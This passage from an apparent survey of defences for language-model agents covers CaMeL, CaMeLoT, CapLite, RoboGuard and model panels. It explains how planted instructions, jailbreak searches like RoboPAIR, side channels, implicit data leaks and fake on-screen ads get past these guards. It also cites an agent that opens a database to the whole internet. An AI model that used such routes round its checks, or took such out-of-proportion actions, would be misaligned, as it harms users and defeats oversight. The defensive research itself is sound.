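3. A "quarantined" language model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a single value in the format of an email address.
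4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it carries the email's untrusted label.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and Bob's address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user.

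An instruction to forward the user's mail has no effect, because the plan contains no step that forwards mail. The attacker might instead trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan would then use the wrong address, and the policy in step 5 would have to stop it. Willison's earlier design separated the two models but had no labels, so it was open to this attack.

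CaMeL is designed so that untrusted text cannot add tool calls to the plan, and cannot supply an argument to a tool if the policy forbids data from that source. This should hold even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, much as a runtime-assurance proof holds whatever action the learned controller takes. It depends on the interpreter, the labels and the policies all being correct. Someone has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date.

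Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL has no theorem proving that its label tracking is sound, and they found gaps in it. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a customer's bank balance is low. It then sends an email if the variable is still "rich". CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the program doesn't change the variable, so it stays public and the email reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues designed a language for writing agents that closes such gaps, with a machine-checked proof.

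CaMeL's policies also examine one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "close every incident ticket you open". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the whole plan before any of it runs. It turns the plan into a state machine and searches for a path that breaks a rule written in temporal logic. If it finds one, the privileged model tries to repair the plan. This can prevent some half-finished tasks, like the hotel booking, but only where the problem is visible in the plan. The agent learns whether the hotel still has a room only by trying to book one.

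### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, messaging, banking and travel. They measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how often planted instructions succeed.

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with 15 openly available language models, 13 of them small. Of 13,935 attacks, 2,322 succeeded without protection and 20 succeeded with CaMeL. But CaMeL also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 59.4% to 24.9%. Part of this loss came from plans that would not run, which leave an agent secure only because it does nothing. With one model, this happened in 68% of attempts because the model returned no code.

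CaMeL also left many ordinary tasks unfinished in other tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 82.7%. These figures come from researchers presenting rival defences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes the performance loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning.

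Better planning may not recover all the lost performance. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking tasks. Some of those tasks may need data from an untrusted source, such as the amount on an emailed invoice, which even a better plan would have to read.

A low attack rate in one test is also weak evidence of a low rate in others. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares two defences that both had a measured attack rate of zero in one setting. In two further settings, the rate for one of them rose to 1.9% and then 6.2%. The other's rate was 0.5% and then zero, although that zero came from only 16 runs.

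### Attacks outside CaMeL's scope

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, identify several attacks that CaMeL was not designed to stop.

- **A malicious request:** CaMeL trusts whatever the user types. If a scammer persuades the user to paste in a harmful instruction, it goes straight to the privileged model.
- **A misleading answer:** A summary of a document may repeat an instruction hidden in it, and a person may then follow that instruction. CaMeL's policies check tool calls, not what the user reads.
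- **Side channels:** Suppose a program visits a web page once for every unit of a secret number. Each visit may be allowed, but the owner of the page can count them.

An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for whatever might appear. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks.

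An approved plan might include a branch that closes a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and when the agent clicked it, the attacker's website opened. Every step was in the approved plan. A policy has little to check here, because a click at the same point on the screen could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. For this reason they left CaMeL's policies out of their system, and they expect any defence against false data on a screen to be probabilistic. Their protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unprotected leading models.

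### RoboGuard and the rules a language model writes

In CaMeL, people write the policies in advance. Doing this for a robot is harder because whether an action is dangerous often depends on what is nearby. For example, driving down a corridor is usually harmless, but stopping in front of an emergency exit during a fire is dangerous.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the plans of a wheeled robot directed by a language model.

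1. The designer writes general safety rules in English. The tests used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of the places it can reach and the objects and people in them.
3. A separate language model reads the rules and the map, then writes specific rules in temporal logic. For example, it might forbid the robot ever to go to region 2 because a person is there.
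4. Ordinary code turns these formulas into an automaton, as a shield does, and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan breaks a rule, the code replaces it with one that complies.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always obeys the formulas, whatever the planning model proposed. But the guard relies on a language model in step 3. That model never receives the user's prompt, so an attacker can't simply use the prompt to make it write weaker rules, though the model can still write the wrong rules.

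The tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit and looking for a weapon. Each was phrased in ten ways, and every version was tried in three types of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for prompts to get past a model's safety training.

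| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Put the request in a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all the safe tasks. In tests of 35 harmful prompts on a real robot, the RoboPAIR attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. This is encouraging, but with no failures in 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 99% confidence. The real-world scenarios were also easier than the hardest simulated ones.

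The remaining failures came from the rule-writing model. In some trials, it needed to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, even though the proof and the code that enforced the formulas stayed the same.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends checking any rules that a language model writes, for example that they are consistent and that engineers can trace them to the system's requirements. Such checks should catch a contradictory formula, but they are less likely to reveal that a formula about the hammer is missing, because someone would first have to realise that the rule against harming people applies to it.

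### What ordinary code can and cannot decide

Ordinary code works well for rules about amounts, identities, permissions and where data came from, but it can't reliably judge the meaning of what an agent writes.

| Ordinary code can enforce | Ordinary code cannot decide |
|---|---|
| The agent spends no more than £100 a day | Whether a purchase is worth the money |
| It opens files in only one folder | Whether it has understood them |
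| Medical records go only to a named doctor | Whether medical advice is true |
| Emails go only to people the user named | Whether an email is manipulative |

Even the rules on the left have to be written carefully. A limit of £100 per payment would still allow ten payments of £90, so to cap total spending, the checker has to keep a running total that the agent can't change.

Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, uses ordinary code to restrict what the agent can do. It carries out a change only if the user's request states, or the user confirms, everything that determines whom or what the change affects, such as the recipient and the amount. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against it. But the same rule forces it to stop and ask if the user writes "pay this invoice" without giving the amount. It completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, although most of its failures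 came from the small models' poor plans rather than from this rule.

CapLite's guarantee doesn't cover the text of a message. An attacker can't change the recipient of an email to Bob, but text planted in a document could still lead the agent to tell Bob something false. Code can check a specific fact against a trusted record, such as whether a bank balance in the email matches the account, but no such record exists for most advice. Whether a message is manipulative also depends on who reads it and what they already believe, and people may disagree.

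### When a panel of models gives approval

Other decisions fall between these extremes. They have a right answer but require an understanding of the situation. He and Yu describe an agent that tries to fix a database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. A simple rule could forbid that change, but it is much harder to write a rule that forbids every change out of proportion to the problem it is meant to solve.

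He and Yu propose giving such decisions to a panel of language models. The agent submits its proposed change and its evidence. Models from different developers, with roles such as security auditor or database administrator, examine the proposal and vote. Riskier changes need stronger support, and some roles have a veto. The panel can't make changes itself. A separate program carries out the change only after checking that the right models voted and that their votes meet the threshold.

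That program can guarantee that no change goes ahead without the panel's approval, if nothing can bypass it. The panel's accuracy is a statistical question. In tests based on 500 scenarios, a single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds to decide.

The improvement depends on the models making different mistakes, as it does with two networks that might miss the same truck. He and Yu therefore treat models from the same family as likely to fail together unless there is evidence that they don't. An attacker could also try to mislead several models at once by planting instructions in the evidence.

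The 0.3% figure excludes ambiguous scenarios, where judgement matters most. Even if that rate held in practice, an agent that proposed one unsafe change a day would get about one approved each year. If that change deleted the only backups, no fallback could restore them.
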